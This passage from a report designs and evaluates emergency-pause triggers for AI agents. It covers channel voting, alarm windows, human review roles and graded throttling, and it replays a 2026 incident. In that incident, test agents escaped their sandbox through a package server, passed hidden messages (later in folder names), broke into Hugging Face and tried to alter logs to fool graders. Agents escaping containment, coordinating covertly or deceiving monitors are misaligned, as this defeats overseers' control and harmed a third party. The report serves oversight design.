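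*AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing economies of AI agents, calculates its rate of false freezes as if alerts were independent. Its watchdog raises an alert when an adjudicator, which approves or rejects the agents' missions, gives 20 approvals in a row. Two alerts about the same adjudicator trigger a freeze. If adjudicators normally approve 85% of missions, the chance of a false alert in 30 days is 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. *AgentCity* squares this to get a 0.15% chance of a false freeze. But both alerts concern the same adjudicator, so whatever caused one is likely to cause the other. An honest adjudicator that happened to receive good missions and approved 95% of them would have a 36% chance of an alert, and a 13% chance of a freeze even if the alerts were independent. *AgentCity* acknowledges that false freezes become a practical problem when the normal approval rate exceeds 90%.

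### How many real emergencies the vote would miss

A short window prevents false pauses but can also prevent real ones, because the four channels work at very different speeds. With a one-hour window, usually only the behavior monitor and the telemetry could signal close enough together to count. The two-out-of-four vote would then be a two-out-of-two vote in which both fast channels must work.

Suppose that out of 100 emergencies, all four channels could detect 80, only one channel could detect another 15, and none could detect the remaining five. Suppose also that each channel independently misses 20% of the emergencies it could detect. With no time limit between signals, the vote misses about two of the 80, all 15 that only one channel could detect, and the five that none could, for a total of 22. With a one-hour window, both fast channels have to detect each of the 80. They fail to in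 29 cases, which raises the total to 49. A rule requiring only one signal would miss eight.

An alarm could instead stay active until somebody investigates and clears it. The same formula then applies, with τ as the average time staff take to clear a false alarm. The vote causes 4.7 false pauses a year if clearing takes a day, and 0.8 if it takes four hours. Faster investigation therefore reduces false pauses without making real alarms expire. The pause could still come late, however. In this example, the two fast channels would pause the agents within hours in about 51 emergencies, but in about 27 others the pause would come days later, after a slow channel raised an alarm.

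These figures for missed emergencies are much less certain than those for false pauses. A company can count its false alarms within a year, but it may have no real emergencies in that time. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill. Such drills would test whether the shutdown works, but not whether the channels detect an emergency. Planted attacks test the channels more directly, as long as they resemble real ones.

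Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates more reliably than AI companies are likely to manage soon. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared the layered defenses of nuclear plants with what AI would need. They found the general principles of independence, diversity and redundancy useful, but advised against copying the specific measures. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, their accidents tend to follow a standard course, and engineers can estimate how often hardware fails. AI systems can fail in many more ways, and the failure rates of their safety mechanisms are harder to assess. A reactor can also return to a safe state by shutting down. Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity as a model because its systems also change quickly and face opponents who look for weak points. Their objection applies mainly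 to the numbers used in a voting calculation. It also makes the assumption that every channel could see 80 of the emergencies seem optimistic.

A designer can partly avoid the problem by not relying on the channel that is hardest to assess. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes a robot that avoids a collision if either its AI image classifier or a separate sensor detects one. The safety claim depends on the sensor alone, because nobody could yet justify one for the classifier. A company could similarly include its AI monitor in the vote but require the other three channels to be good enough without it. Under the same assumptions, those three would miss about 10% of the emergencies that all the channels could detect, and all four would miss under 3%.

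### Replaying the events of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face provides one real sequence of warnings to test the trigger on. The dates come from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with agents that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could download software from an internal package server, which they exploited to reach the internet and leave messages for each other.

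| Date | Event | Nearest channel in the design |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Staff see an agent using a message board shared by the agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Behavior monitor |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Security telemetry |
| July 5 | After the package server fails, a monitoring alert leads staff to find that agents had taken control of it | Security telemetry |
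| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who did it | Third-party report, unconfirmed |
| July 19 | A security tool detects unusual activity by internal accounts | Security telemetry |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that their evidence matches | Third-party report, confirmed |

A one-signal rule would have paused the agents in May, 46 days before the break-in began. The two-out-of-four vote would have needed a second signal from a different channel, which came 32 days after the first, on June 27. The two signals were too far apart to count together under a window of an hour, a day or a week. Another alert followed eight days later, on July 5, but it and the June 27 alert both came from OpenAI's security monitoring, so they count as one channel. The next pair, Hugging Face's disclosure and the alert on July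 19, came after the harm. If third-party reports count only once confirmed, the vote would have triggered a pause on July 20 at the earliest, when OpenAI was already stopping the tests.

A 32-day window would have paused the agents on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. But choosing that window now would fit the design to one case and make the vote nearly useless against false alarms. If each channel gave one false alarm per month, about 46 of the 48 each year would arrive while another channel's alarm was still active. The rule that keeps alarms active until somebody clears them would have done better, but only if nobody had cleared the May observation first. The staff who saw it might have dismissed it as an agent cheating on a test.

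Hindsight makes a one-signal rule look better in this case than it would have looked to someone deciding in May. People study this incident because it ended in a break-in, and OpenAI has not published how many similar observations led to nothing. If staff saw something comparable every week, a one-signal rule would have stopped the tests about 50 times a year, and managers might have abolished it before May. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 cases of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept. But even a collection that large cannot show what share of alarms are real, because it includes only cases of harm and leaves out false alarms.

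An early pause might also have failed to prevent the break-in. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI took the package server offline, rebuilt it with the known weakness blocked, and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet on July 8, now leaving messages in folder names instead of in files.

That change of method suggests that agents can adapt to their monitors, which is another difference from a reactor, where the pressure does not adapt to the gauges. OpenAI also found agents trying to alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automatic graders, although none of the attempts it saw affected the records that the monitors read. If agents learned to hide from the behavior monitor, so that it missed 80% of emergencies instead of 20%, the vote would miss 8.5% of the emergencies that all four channels could otherwise detect, up from 2.7%. If the evaluators read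 the same misleading logs and also missed 80%, the vote would miss 24%. A company would therefore have to keep measuring how well its channels detect emergencies, and telemetry outside the agents' control would become more valuable over time.

### Approving, adding or canceling a pause

People could have any of three roles after the vote. They might have to approve each pause, be able to add pauses of their own, or be able to cancel a pause within a fixed time. The third arrangement is pause by default, and OpenAI adopted a version of it after the break-in. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitor detects something concerning. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

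To compare these roles, suppose that staff wrongly dismiss 10% of real alarms and are still undecided on another 20% after 30 minutes. They correctly dismiss 70% of false alarms, mistake 10% for real and are undecided on 20%. If they can add pauses, they would catch half of the emergencies that the vote missed and add one unnecessary pause a year. As above, with alarms that stay active until cleared, the vote causes 4.7 false pauses a year and misses 22% of emergencies.

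| Role of people | False pauses a year | Missed emergencies | Added delay | To force a pause | To block a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 22% | None | Falsify two channels | Silence three channels |
| Must approve | 0.5 | 46% | Until someone approves | Falsify two channels and deceive the reviewer | Silence three channels, or deceive or delay the reviewer |
| Can add a pause | 5.7 | 11% | None | Falsify two channels or deceive one person | Silence three channels and keep staff from noticing |
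| Can cancel within 30 minutes | 1.4 | 30% | Up to 30 minutes | Falsify two channels and keep the reviewer from disproving the alarm | Silence three channels or deceive the reviewer |

The table counts an emergency as missed if staff did not approve a pause within 30 minutes. It leaves out mistakes in clearing single alarms, and including them would make every row worse.

If staff wrongly dismiss 10% of real alarms, requiring their approval for a pause will miss at least 10% of emergencies, even with perfect sensors. Pausing by default has the same minimum, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alarm also cancels the pause. It does better than required approval only when the reviewer is absent or undecided, which is why it misses 30% of emergencies instead of 46%. Staff errors add no such minimum only when people cannot stop the pause from starting.

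The 10% is a guess, but people do dismiss real alarms. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, and staff blamed a familiar problem with condensation. According to Perez, the resulting release of toxic gas killed four workers. Staff who supervise AI agents may do worse, because the large volume of activity causes fatigue and automation bias, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

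The question staff must answer also matters. On June 27, OpenAI's staff investigated the network scan, connected it to the test and advised that stopping was not required. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to continue the test. Because the scan was real, the same people with the same evidence should have paused the test.

A delay of up to an hour might have been acceptable in this case, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. The larger weakness is that people still have to act. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

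Giving people the power to add a pause results in the fewest missed emergencies in the table, but only if people use it. Perez recounts that a man was caught in an escalator at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two cases are weak evidence, but AI staff would presumably also need reminders that they may stop the work and will not be punished for a mistake.

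The best role depends on how often real emergencies happen. Suppose a missed emergency is 100 times worse than a false pause, the ratio used earlier in the report. Required approval then does the least harm on average if emergencies come less often than about once in 16 years. Pause by default is best if they come between once in 16 years and once in four, and letting staff add pauses is best if they come more often. If a missed emergency is 1,000 times worse, these boundaries move to about 160 and 40 years. Nobody knows the true frequency, but required approval is best only if emergencies are very rare or fairly mild.

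### A graded response

The trigger described so far has only one response, a full pause. A graded version could throttle the agents at one signal and pause them at two. Throttling might mean cutting their access to outside networks, limiting how many can run, and freezing the services they share. Freezing shared services would have mattered at OpenAI, where agents used a shared package server to reach the internet and to communicate.

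Engineers already grade protection this way. *OperAItor* describes a process in which too much liquid in the reactor stops the fresh feed and the heating, while high pressure in the column also stops the reactor outlet and the steam and fully opens the cooling. These protections work separately from the language model that helps run the plant. Alex Goryachev (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is working towards "tiered responses for misalignment".

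When one signal fires, the system should copy the logs to storage that the agents cannot alter. It should do this before it restricts anything because, as Perez points out, cutting the power can destroy the records needed to reconstruct an incident. Stopping a model also leaves its scheduled tasks and the instructions it has already sent in place, so the system would have to cancel those tasks and block the tools that could still carry out the instructions.

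Grading helps most with emergencies that only one channel detects. Of the 100 emergencies in the earlier example, the vote triggers a pause in 78. Another 14 produce one signal, so the agents are throttled rather than paused, and eight produce no signal. On May 26, a throttle that cut outside access and froze the package server would probably have closed the route the agents were using without stopping the tests altogether.

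The amount of work lost to false alarms depends heavily on how quickly staff investigate. Suppose throttled agents do half as much work, and each full pause lasts two days because restarting is slow. If staff take a day to clear a false alarm, 48 throttles lose 24 days of work a year and 4.7 pauses lose another nine or so. If they take four hours, throttling loses four days and pauses lose less than two. Pausing fully for two days at every alarm would lose 96 days. Part of the difference arises because only pauses with two signals require the slow restart. If staff could lift a full pause after four hours, pausing at every alarm would lose only eight days a year. An attacker who could falsify one channel could still throttle the agents repeatedly.

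Restarting should need separate approval from someone who does not run the paused project. Otherwise a manager under pressure could undo the pause as easily as a reviewer could have canceled it. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* describes a proposal for several outside regulators to approve certain training tasks before they begin. This arrangement would suit a restart better than an emergency stop, because the agents would stay paused while the regulators reached agreement. *AgentCity* instead lifts a freeze automatically after 72 hours. That protects users from a forgotten freeze, but a dangerous system could resume before the investigation is finished.

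The conditions for restarting should also be stricter than the absence of an alarm. In the *OperAItor* process, the column protection acts at 1.35 bar but resets only when the pressure falls below 1.28, so the plant does not keep switching on and off around the limit. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a period in which a few of them run without outside access and no channel raises an alarm. OpenAI's restart on July 7 followed the repair of a known weakness, and agents found another way out the next day. To catch that, the approver would have needed a new test in which agents as capable as the ones about to return tried to break out of the rebuilt environment.
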